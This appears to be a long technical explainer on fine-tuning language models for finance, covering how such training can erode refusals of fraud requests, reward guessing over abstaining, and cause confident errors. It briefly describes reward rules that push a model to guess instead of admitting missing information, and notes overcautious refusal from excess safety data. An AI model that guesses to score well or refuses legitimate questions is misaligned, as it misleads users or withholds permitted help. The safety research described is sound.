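# Keeping a Language Model Safe and Aware of Its Limits When Adapting It to Finance

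## What adapting a general model to finance changes

A finance-adapted language model is a general-purpose model that a developer has trained further on financial material, such as company filings, news, professional exam questions and customer-service transcripts. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Companies and research groups build these models to read reports, check compliance and answer clients' questions. The further training usually raises scores on financial tests. It can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests and lead it to state wrong answers with confidence. Developers who publish such models seldom measure either of these risks.

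### From pretrained model to finance-adapted model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a prospectus or a chat-room argument equally well, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. Developers train the model on prompts paired with desired answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The result is an aligned model, the sort most people know as a chatbot. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a financial reasoning model, cites an estimate that post-training takes less than 1% of all training computation. The model therefore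 learns to refuse late in training and with little computation. This alone does not show that refusals are fragile, but it makes it less surprising when a modest amount of further training disturbs them.

Finance developers start from models at different stages of training. Baidu's Qianfan team started from a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters (weights) in the *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025). In *DianJin-R1*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from two of Alibaba's aligned models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. A developer who starts from a pretrained model has to add refusals afterwards, while an aligned model already has refusals that the developer may damage.

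Continued pre-training further trains a model to predict the next token, this time in domain text. It mainly changes the facts, vocabulary and style the model can reproduce. Baidu's team used tens of billions of tokens of financial text and mixed in general text to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities as new training overwrites them. On FinanceIQ, a set of 7,173 Chinese multiple-choice questions, the model's score rose from 74.50 to 79.59 after a broad first pass and to 80.43 after a second pass on denser material. Predicting the next token in financial text does not specifically train a model to refuse requests or to indicate when it cannot answer.

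Supervised fine-tuning on financial examples changes how the model responds to a question. Zhu and colleagues built their training examples from Chinese qualification exams, numerical questions about company reports, and customer-service dialogues that reviewers had checked for compliance breaches. For the exam and report questions, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out the reasoning, and GPT-4o then checked each answer and its reasoning against the reference. Each of the roughly 38,000 resulting examples pairs a question with a definite answer, so they include many demonstrations of answering and hardly any of declining to answer.

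In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Both Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several answers (eight, in DianJin-R1), a rule scores them, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. DianJin-R1's accuracy reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, "the question does not say enough" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average, so the reward favours guessing. The DianJin-R1 paper does not discuss this.

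Baidu's pipeline has three rounds of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning: one for financial reasoning and calculation, one for using outside tools such as databases, and a last one to align the specialised skills with general human preferences. The order matters when interpreting safety results, because a refusal test run before the final round measures an earlier version of the model.

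Any of these methods can train all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small addition. It freezes an original weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of *B* and *A*), LoRA adjusts about 65,500. The learned addition is called an adapter, and a developer can store it separately from the model. Even a small adapter can still make a model less safe, because *BA* acts on everything that passes through the layer, including requests for help with fraud. A developer can use the parameter count to estimate the cost of training, but it is a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour will shift.

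### From BloombergGPT to finance agents

The history of these models begins in March 2023 with BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch instead of adapting a general model (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). The training data consisted of 363 billion tokens of financial text, much of it from the company's own archives, and 345 billion tokens of general text.

Few organisations could copy that. Three months later, Yang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *FinGPT*, proposed adapting open models instead, and used LoRA to cut the number of trainable parameters from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million. They put one round of adaptation at under $300, against about $3 million for training BloombergGPT. The BloombergGPT figure is a rough estimate by outsiders, and a second paper also called *FinGPT* (2023) gives $2.67 million and half as many hours of computing. Even so, the difference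 of roughly ten thousand to one explains why adaptation became the normal route. Developers can also afford to repeat it as financial facts go out of date. By May 2025, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *FinLoRA*, had compared five LoRA methods on 19 financial datasets and found an average gain of 36% over the unadapted models.

Financial reasoning models followed in 2025. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and reinforcement learning rewards the steps that lead to correct results. Fin-R1, released in March, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 60,091 worked examples. DianJin-R1 came a month later, and its gains were uneven, as gains from adaptation often are. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 77.95% to 86.74% on Chinese exam questions and from 56.50% to 96.00% at spotting compliance breaches in 200 customer-service dialogues, but only from 79.51%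 to 80.82% on questions about company reports.

In 2026 developers have been further training models that were already adapted to finance. *QuantEval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of quantitative finance tasks, took the 7-billion-parameter DianJin-R1, fine-tuned it again on about 57,000 examples and then applied more reinforcement learning. Two full rounds of financial training separate the result from the original Alibaba model and whatever refusals that model had. Meanwhile general models have kept improving. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter finance model that averages 74.6% across its benchmarks. Qwen3-32B, a general model four times the size, averages 74.7% with no financial adaptation, so the main benefit of the financial training was getting about the same score from a smaller model.

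The newest systems are agents, which search for documents and run calculations over many steps. In an agent, the software around the model can matter more than the model's weights. In *FinanceHarness* (2026), reinforcement learning on 172 tasks added 0.4 points to a system whose tools already worked without it. *Mint-Agent* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents finance agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team trained separate expert models for financial reasoning and for long research tasks, then combined them, partly by merging their weights. In the team's own tests, the larger agent scored 98.33% on RFC-Bench, a financial benchmark, about three points above Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly four above GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven benchmarks in that evaluation measure financial reasoning or research.

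### Three failures

None of these scores says much about what goes wrong when a financial model misbehaves, and quite different things can go wrong.

If a user asks how to pass drug money through a restaurant's accounts so that it looks like sales revenue, a model that explains how is helping to launder money. The request is clearly harmful, so the model should refuse it.

Suppose a retired client who will need her savings within a year asks where to put them, and the model recommends a leveraged fund, which uses borrowing to magnify gains and losses. Her request is harmless, but the answer is at fault because conduct rules in many countries require a firm to check that a product suits a retail client. Refusing to answer would not help her either; a competent adviser would ask about her circumstances and suggest something else. DianJin-R1's 96% came from recognising breaches in transcripts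 of human agents, and a model can do that well and still recommend the leveraged fund when giving advice itself.

A confident error needs no bad intent and no conflict of interest. Liu and colleagues print a sample answer in which Fin-R1 compares a bank deposit with a government bond for a client who has 500,000 yuan. The model treats the bond's 60,000 yuan of interest as free of income tax, which is correct in China. Suppose an American investor asks the same model whether she owes federal income tax on the interest from her Treasury bonds, and it says no. She does owe it. Applying a fact from one setting where it does not hold is called erroneous knowledge transfer, and it is hard to spot because the sums around it can be perfectly sound. If a 20% tax applied to the bond in Fin-R1's example, as the model assumes for the deposit, the bond's advantage would shrink from about 16,500 yuan to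 about 4,500. The recommendation would survive, but the client would expect 12,000 yuan that she will not get. (No one reports Fin-R1 making this mistake. The example only shows how easily it could arise.)

### Refusal, abstention and confidence

A model refuses when it declines a request because fulfilling it would do harm. It abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or the question lacks the necessary information. The model should refuse the laundering request but abstain on a tax question that names no country, preferably by asking which country the user means. If it turns down a harmless request, such as a student's question about how banks detect laundering, that is a false refusal. A model may say "I can't help with that" in any of these cases, so a test that only counts unanswered questions will mix them up.

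General safety means refusing or safely handling harmful requests of any kind, including requests for help with violence. Finance-specific safety covers requests for help with fraud, money laundering or breaking conduct rules. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of harmful financial requests for testing models, divides these requests into eleven kinds of crime and three kinds of ethical violation, including harming customers' interests. The ethical categories come from the code of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Regulators' suitability rules are separate and more detailed.

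Confident errors concern a model's knowledge boundary, which separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them are correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct, whether that confidence is stated as a number or only implied by the wording.

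Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, removed a necessary premise from finance exam questions, such as the accounting standard that applies, and made "none of the above" the correct choice. On 367 English questions, the finance model XuanYuan3-70B picked that option 84.7% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 92.9%. The gap between those figures understates its overconfidence, because its explanations named the missing premise in only 8.4% of cases. Fin-R1 named it in 42.5%, yet its stated confidence was almost the same, at 93.8%, so a user who saw only the confidence figures could not have told the two models apart. Fin-R1 was trained with GRPO and did best here, which weakens the worry about rewards that favour guessing, although it still failed to name the missing premise more than half the time.

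### Why one failure can improve without the others

A model can refuse every criminal request it receives and still misstate the tax on a bond with 95% confidence. Refusing depends on how the model handles the purpose of a request, while avoiding confident errors depends on how well its confidence matches what it can answer. The model may know how a laundering scheme works but not the answer to an innocent tax question. Training also affects the two separately. A thousand extra examples of refused fraud requests contain no information about which tax questions the model gets wrong, and a round of continued pre-training could teach it the tax code while weakening its refusals.

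A model can resist requests about crimes much better than requests about ethical violations, or the reverse. Hou and colleagues tested two general models with an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request. GPT-5.1 complied fully with 35% of the requests about crimes and 67% of those about ethical violations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 complied fully with 89% and 71%. The ethics figures come from only 75 requests per model, and neither model is adapted to finance, but the reversal is large enough that it is unwise to infer one kind of safety from the other.

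It is harder to tell how financial training itself affects refusals, because few studies measure safety on financial models. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for DianJin-R1. Baidu's team included benchmarks with safety and compliance items, but Hou and colleagues class one of them, FinEval, as a test of whether a model knows the regulations. Such a test doesn't measure whether the model will help someone break them. Hou and colleagues' own main experiment covered six models, only one of them a finance model, XuanYuan-13B. It complied with plain harmful requests more often than the general models, which almost never did. This fits the expectation that financial training makes models refuse less, but the comparison is weak because the team kept only requests that one of those general models had already refused, and did not test XuanYuan-13B against the model it was built from.

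A cleaner comparison uses a finance model and an aligned model built from the same pretrained model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) compares an 8-billion-parameter finance model with the aligned Llama 3 model in this way. The finance model did better on financial tasks and clearly worse on two sets of general harmful prompts. Its developers had trained it on financial material without a separate safety stage, so the result reflects missing safety training and doesn't measure how many refusals an aligned model would lose if it were adapted to finance. As a repair, the paper adds together a domain vector, which is the domain-trained model's weights minus the pretrained model's, and an alignment vector, which is the aligned model's weights minus those same pretrained weights. It left finance-specific safety, such as fraud and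 unsuitable products, to future work.

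## Deciding whether to fine-tune, and from which model

A bank can use a general aligned model for financial work without fine-tuning it. Software can search the bank's documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt. This is called retrieval. The bank can also give the model tools, such as a calculator or a database query. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the training that taught it to refuse stays intact. Fine-tuning is riskier and costs more to repeat, so it makes sense only when it adds something that retrieval and tools cannot.

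### What each route adds and puts at risk

| Route | What it adds | What it puts at risk | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with retrieval and tools | Current facts, exact sums, passages a user can check | Nothing in the weights; answers go wrong when the search finds the wrong passage | Delete the document or disconnect the tool |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A task, a format or a tone | Refusals and some older skills | Remove the adapter |
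| Full fine-tuning | The same, with more room for new knowledge | Refusals and older skills | Go back to a saved copy |
| Continued pre-training | The facts, vocabulary and style of the field | Instruction following and refusals, if the model had them | Go back to a saved copy |
| Reinforcement learning | Multi-step reasoning on questions with checkable answers | Some simple tasks; abstention, if the reward favours guessing | Go back to a saved copy, or remove the adapter if there is one |

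Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, unless the developer has added *BA* into *W* and discarded the original *W*. After full fine-tuning, a developer can't reliably remove the effect of a single bad example, so they have to return to a saved copy and train again. *ASDA* (2026), which proposes a training-free method for financial reasoning, points out that developers must also repeat their fine-tuning whenever they replace the underlying model. They can reuse a collection of documents unchanged with the new model.

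### Whether finance-adapted models still beat general ones

The fairest test compares a finance-adapted model with the model it came from. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) did this for models their company, Dragon LLM, had built from aligned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same two million examples, 54% of them financial. The adapted Qwen3-32B scored higher than the original on 11 of 13 English financial tests. The adapted Llama 3.1 70B improved on seven and got worse on six, and the adapted Gemma 3 12B improved on five and got worse on four.

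Even for a single skill, scores could rise on one test and fall on another. On FiQA, a test of financial sentiment, the Qwen model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.85, and the other two models also improved. On Financial PhraseBank, another sentiment test, the Gemma model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.68. The Qwen model also lost much of its programming ability, falling from 0.88 to 0.50 on HumanEval. The developer reported these figures itself, but they include enough poor results to be credible.

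With newer models, ordinary fine-tuning can lower financial scores too. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, tested models on 778 questions about professional exams, trading and company reports. Supervised fine-tuning cut Qwen3.5-4B from 75.2% to 72.0% and Gemma-4-12B from 77.5% to 73.5%. The team then repeated the training with self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the starting model acts as a teacher. The model learns to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the financial answers, with the loss

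*L* = 0.8 *L*(match the teacher) + 0.2 *L*(financial answers).

Qwen3.5-4B reached 78.0% and Gemma-4-12B reached 79.2%. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning added 3.0 points to each of two smaller, older Qwen models. A further round on the self-distilled Gemma model added only 0.4 points, or three questions. The results suggest that the training method now matters more than the amount of financial data, although the team did not test whether any of these methods preserved refusals.

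Finance-adapted models look worse when compared with general models of the same size that may not share their base model. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), which draws on real users' questions, the best finance-adapted model averaged 35.7%, 5.6 points below the same-sized general model Qwen3-32B. The best open general model, which has 235 billion parameters, averaged 53.3%.

A finance model can fall behind because general models keep improving after it is trained. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents and scored them by F1, which combines the share of errors a model found with the share of its reported errors that were real. The 7-billion-parameter finance model DianJin-R1 scored 15.81%, better than the Qwen2.5 model its developers started from. Qwen3-8B, a general model of nearly the same size from the next generation, scored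 39.99%. On this task, moving to the newer general model improved the score far more than financial training did.

Some developers report the opposite. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its finance models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, beat Qwen3 models of the same sizes on three financial tests and kept their general reasoning. Mint-Agent's reported lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is more recent, but it comes from a whole agent rather than an adapted model alone.

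*InvestPhilBench* (2026) concludes from the literature that adapting models to finance greatly improves classification, sentiment analysis and name recognition, but does not close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. Its own trial compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with smaller finance models, so differences in size explain some of that gap. The conclusion is still a reasonable default, and a developer who expects financial training to improve reasoning should first test the newest general model they can afford to run.

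### Ke and colleagues' recipe and what it forgot

*Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of how to adapt an aligned model. The Salesforce team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested each stage of training separately.

Continued pre-training on its own severely damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The team measured this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The starting model scored 7.89. After continued pre-training on financial text it scored 1.00, and mixing in general text made no difference. General text alone gave 1.01, so the damage came from training an aligned model on plain text, whatever the subject. Supervised fine-tuning did much less harm, with scores of 6.21 after training on financial examples only and 7.20 after training on a mixture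 of financial and general examples.

The team's solution was to do both at once. Each training run mixed plain text with instruction examples in roughly equal amounts, using the loss

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens),

where *m*ₜ is 1 for every token of plain text and for every token of an answer, and 0 for the tokens of an instruction. The model therefore kept practising how to answer while it absorbed the financial text. The team had collected about 8 billion tokens of text and 3 million prompts, and cut the text down to match the prompts.

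A last stage used about 32,000 prompts from preparation material for the CFA exams, which investment analysts take. It trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely. A second model marked whole solutions right or wrong. It also found the first wrong step in a faulty solution and wrote a correction, and the two versions of the step formed a training pair.

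The finished model, Llama-Fin, scored as follows:

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-Fin | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Financial PhraseBank (%) | 73.09 | 91.13 | 82.16 |
| Sentiment, FiQA (%) | 77.87 | 95.32 | 68.51 |
| Financial knowledge, MMLU-Finance (%) | 65.71 | 64.20 | 86.52 |
| Hard CFA questions (%) | 34.44 | 55.56 | 74.44 |
| Predicting insurance claims, one of two datasets (%) | 96.98 | 35.14 | 96.60 |
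| Instruction following, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.88 | 7.36 | 9.10 |

The sentiment tests resemble tasks in the training data, so the large gains there show how well the model learned those tasks but are little evidence of its ability in finance generally. The hard CFA set has only 90 questions, and the model answered 19 more of them correctly than before. Llama-Fin beat its starting model on 12 of 17 financial tasks that were new to it, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 13. It also scored slightly lower than its starting model on financial knowledge, despite all the financial text it was trained on.

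Most of the collapse on insurance claims came in the last stage; the model still scored 86.57% before it. Ke and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning hurts performance on tasks that are easy without it. Accuracy can also overstate a model's ability on data like this, because a model that always predicts "no claim" scores well when few customers claim. Either way, a developer who tested the model only on exam questions after the last stage would have seen a clear success.

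None of the tests contained harmful requests, so the recovery on MT-Bench shows that the model could follow instructions again, but not that it still refused harmful ones.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

LoRA is often enough to teach a model a defined task, and Wang and colleagues used it for all the gains they measured. Ke and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when they trained only on instruction examples, but full fine-tuning was clearly better once they added financial text. A developer who wants a model to absorb new knowledge therefore has a reason to train all the weights.

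Developers often choose LoRA because they expect it to forget less, and the evidence mostly supports this, though none of it comes from finance. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small model that classifies text, on a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still had higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more during training. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.

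*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes the usual comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In its experiments, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA when it used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). LoRA's advantage may therefore come partly from how researchers set up the comparison, and a developer should try several learning rates before choosing between the two methods.

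Aveni, a company that builds models for UK financial services, trains all the parameters of its FinLLM instead of using LoRA. Its *Aligning LLMs to Financial Services* says this is because LoRA "introduced instability in our model". Aveni publishes no measurements of that instability and does not say which LoRA settings it tried, so this is a developer's claim about one model. The full runs took only 90 to 120 minutes on four H100 chips. Finance made up a fixed 25% of the training mix. Aveni also trained on safety data, but warns that too much of it makes a model refuse legitimate questions. Compared with the March 2025 version, scores rose from 0.48 to 0.51 on general financial tests and from 0.61 to 0.62 on UK ones. These figures do not separate the effect of full training from that of the new data.

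### A pretrained or an aligned starting point

Ke and colleagues' MT-Bench result is a strong argument against training an aligned model at length on plain text. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, had already found problems with output format, knowledge, reliability and, above all, repetition in such models.

Other studies make continued pre-training look much safer. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), models such as Llama-3.2-3B stayed within 0.01 of their starting averages across 13 general tests. The results are compatible, because such tests measure knowledge and common sense, which a model can keep while losing the habit of following instructions. But knowledge can decline too. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model lost general accuracy as continued pre-training grew longer.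 Mixing in some general text reduced the loss.

A developer with billions of tokens of financial text therefore has good reason to start from a pretrained model, which has no instruction-following ability to lose. But the resulting model will not have been aligned, so it may explain how to split cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting threshold as readily as it explains bond duration. Training it on exam questions will not teach it the difference. The developer must either plan for full alignment training or transfer alignment from a related model. *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (2024) took an approach similar to the second with a Japanese model. Continued pre-training raised the model's overall financial score from 0.4335 to 0.4716, and the team then added instruction following through model merging, which combines the weights of trained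 models by arithmetic.

For smaller jobs, an aligned model is the better starting point because it already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. To add a limited set of facts, *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) turns them into instruction examples and trains on those instead of plain text. This preserved general skills better than continued pre-training did.

Caillaut and colleagues started from aligned models partly to preserve their safeguards against toxic output, with inconsistent results. They tested the models on 860 adversarial prompts and scored the toxicity of the answers. After training on the same data, toxicity fell by 66% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose by 285% in the 8-billion-parameter one, each relative to its starting model. The absolute scores stayed low, but the scorer detects only toxic language, so it would miss politely worded instructions for money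 laundering. Still, a developer cannot predict from the data alone how fine-tuning will affect a model's safety.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, offer a possible explanation. If fine-tuning keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model, then

safety loss after training ≤ safety loss before + *L* × ε,

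where *L* measures how sharply the safety loss can change near the aligned weights. Small changes are safe if *L* is small, but the developer does not know *L* in advance and it can differ between models. Holding the weights close also limits what the model can learn. In the team's experiments it cost more skill than adding alignment examples to the training data did. Those experiments used general instructions as a stand-in for safety data, so they support the mathematics without showing how many refusals a real finance model would lose.

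### Keeping the original checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The developer should keep checkpoints of the pretrained model, its aligned version and the model at the end of each training stage, because later repairs require them. For example, Hayrapetyan and colleagues averaged the weights of a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with those of the starting model. The starting model scored 75.2%, the fine-tuned model 73.1% and the averaged model 76.1%.

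The repair in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* adds the domain vector and the alignment vector to the pretrained weights, so it needs the pretrained, finance and aligned checkpoints. A developer who has kept only the finance model cannot calculate either vector. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage is no obstacle. The developer should record the exact version of each model and keep its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because a publisher may later change or withdraw the files. The starting model is also the only fair reference for a refusal test, because without it nobody can tell whether the financial training caused a weak result or the weakness was already there.

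### Two worked decisions

A bank that wants an assistant to quote its current product terms should use a general aligned model, with retrieval over its current product documents and a database lookup for the rates. If the bank cuts the rate on a savings account from 4.1% to 3.6%, a model that learned the old rate in training may keep quoting 4.1% until someone retrains it, whereas with retrieval the bank replaces one document.

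Financial training would add little here and might do harm. When Caillaut and colleagues tested their models with retrieval, the share of claims supported by the supplied documents fell after financial training from 0.90 to 0.84 for Llama 70B and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Gemma, and did not change for Qwen. They attribute this partly to an automated judge that gave lower scores to short answers. One of their examples shows a problem that retrieval does not solve. The question asked about cash flow in 2023, but the retrieved passage gave two figures, $5,641 and $9,108, without their years. The finance model answered with one figure and its starting model with the other, when the right response was to say that the passage did not show which figure was for 2023.

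The bank should test the assistant with missing, outdated and ambiguous documents before considering any training. If the answers are correct but badly formatted, a small LoRA adapter can fix the formatting. The training examples should include the retrieved passages, so that the model learns to read the terms from the prompt rather than memorise them. The bank should run the same refusal tests with and without the adapter.

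A classifier that labels news as positive, neutral or negative for a company is a much better candidate for fine-tuning. The task is narrow, labelled examples exist, and Ke and colleagues' training improved an 8-billion-parameter model's sentiment scores enough to beat GPT-4o. Broad financial training lowered one sentiment score in two of Caillaut and colleagues' three models, so the developer should train on the labelling task itself and compare the result with a current general model on a few hundred of their own headlines.

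A small BERT-style model may be enough to classify the headlines. It outputs only one of three labels, so it has no refusals to lose, and forgetting other tasks does not matter if it will never perform them. That removes the main argument for LoRA, and full fine-tuning takes little compute at this size. The classifier may still be overconfident, so the developer should check its calibration on held-out headlines and send the uncertain ones to a person. If the developer uses a chat model instead, they should restrict its output to the three labels and keep the fine-tuned weights out of any assistant that talks to customers.

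## Checking the training data for unfamiliar facts, outdated rules and bad advice

Some fine-tuning examples are accurate but still damage the model, because their facts are new to it and learning them disrupts its existing knowledge. Others state rules that are outdated or apply in a different country, or contain advice that no competent adviser would give. Zhu and colleagues checked DianJin-R1's training answers against reference answers, but this kind of check misses these faults whenever the reference answers share them.

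Hayrapetyan and colleagues warn that public financial instruction sets may repeat templates, lack context and include answers of uneven quality. They rewrote and filtered one such set, Finance-Instruct-500K, then trained on 4,475 examples from it.

### Facts the model did not already know

Researchers had long suspected that training a model to state facts it has no basis for would teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

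To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | How the model answers before training | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most likely answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
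| MaybeKnown | Its most likely answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most likely answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

The team built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest. When half the training facts were unknown, it fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

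A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples).

If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers the score by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the measured fall. Learning unknown facts also hurt performance on questions about relations absent from the training data, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0.

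When the team trained only on unknown facts for 50 passes, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts dropped to 55.8%. But training only on HighlyKnown facts gave a lower peak accuracy than training only on MaybeKnown facts (40.5% against 43.6%), so a developer shouldn't discard everything the model is unsure of.

Stopping training when accuracy peaked avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts from the training data did too, and it barely lowered peak accuracy. The team also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered only 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those, so it correctly answered about 36% of all questions instead of 43%.

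These experiments used one model and one-line answers, with no financial material. Later studies have extended them to other models and longer answers.

### What later studies confirm and dispute

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The replication is not fully independent, because one of the original researchers took part. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the team trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

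Gekhman and colleagues thought that training on new facts did harm probably because the model learned a habit of answering without any basis, but Kaplan and colleagues disagree. To test this explanation, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally new, so a habit of guessing should have done equal harm. However, after training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most four with the codes.

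Their explanation is that a model stores a fact by linking its internal representation of a subject, *k*, to an answer. Learning a fact about a new subject then also changes the scores of possible answers about an old one:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × (pull towards the new answer) × (*k* of the new subject · *k* of the old subject).

The last term is the overlap between the two representations. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so teaching the model about the code barely changes that answer. Financial data is full of nearly identical names, such as the share classes of one fund or the subsidiaries of one bank. Kaplan and colleagues did not test such names, but if their account is right, new facts about one subsidiary would be especially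 likely to corrupt what the model knows about another.

The harm depends not only on the amount of new material but also on whether the training data includes familiar facts of the same kind. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first taught a model about 2,000 of them, so they knew exactly which facts were new during fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same kind. When it did contain them, accuracy declined only gradually until the new facts dominated.

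A general model has probably seen hardly any of a bank's own product terms, for example, so the whole category is new to it even if those terms make up 2% of the training set. Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19% on tasks worded like the unfamiliar one, and by 6 to 7% on tasks worded differently. Using the same template for every question in a customer-service dataset may therefore spread errors widely.

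Teaching a model new facts with LoRA can still damage what it already knows. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. The model learned all of them when given 500 and 98% when given 3,000. But training on just ten moved about a quarter of the facts in a 21,036-question test to a worse knowledge category and only 2% to a better one. Adding one well-known fact for each new one reduced the share that got worse to 18%. The team used a high learning rate and ten passes over the data, so gentler settings might do less damage. The trained models also became more confident and seldom declined to answer.

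The evidence closest to everyday fine-tuning comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026), which used long answers to ordinary requests instead of one-line facts. The researchers split each training answer into separate claims and tested whether a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could recall each one. It could recall about 79% of the factual claims, and another model then rewrote the answers without the rest.

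Training on the rewritten answers made the model more accurate and much more cautious. When the team asked it for biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that the evidence supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But it declined to write 252 of them, up from 4 before the training, and the number of correct claims halved. On a broader test of 500 subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and the model declined 55 times, up from 2.

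Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of factual claims in the training answers that were known. All versions had the same number of answers and the same 302 examples of declining to answer. On the biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. Removing a few unknown claims from a dataset made up mostly of them may therefore achieve little. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that examples of saying "I don't know" have much less effect when the model learns to guess from the rest of the data.

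### Ways to learn new facts with less damage

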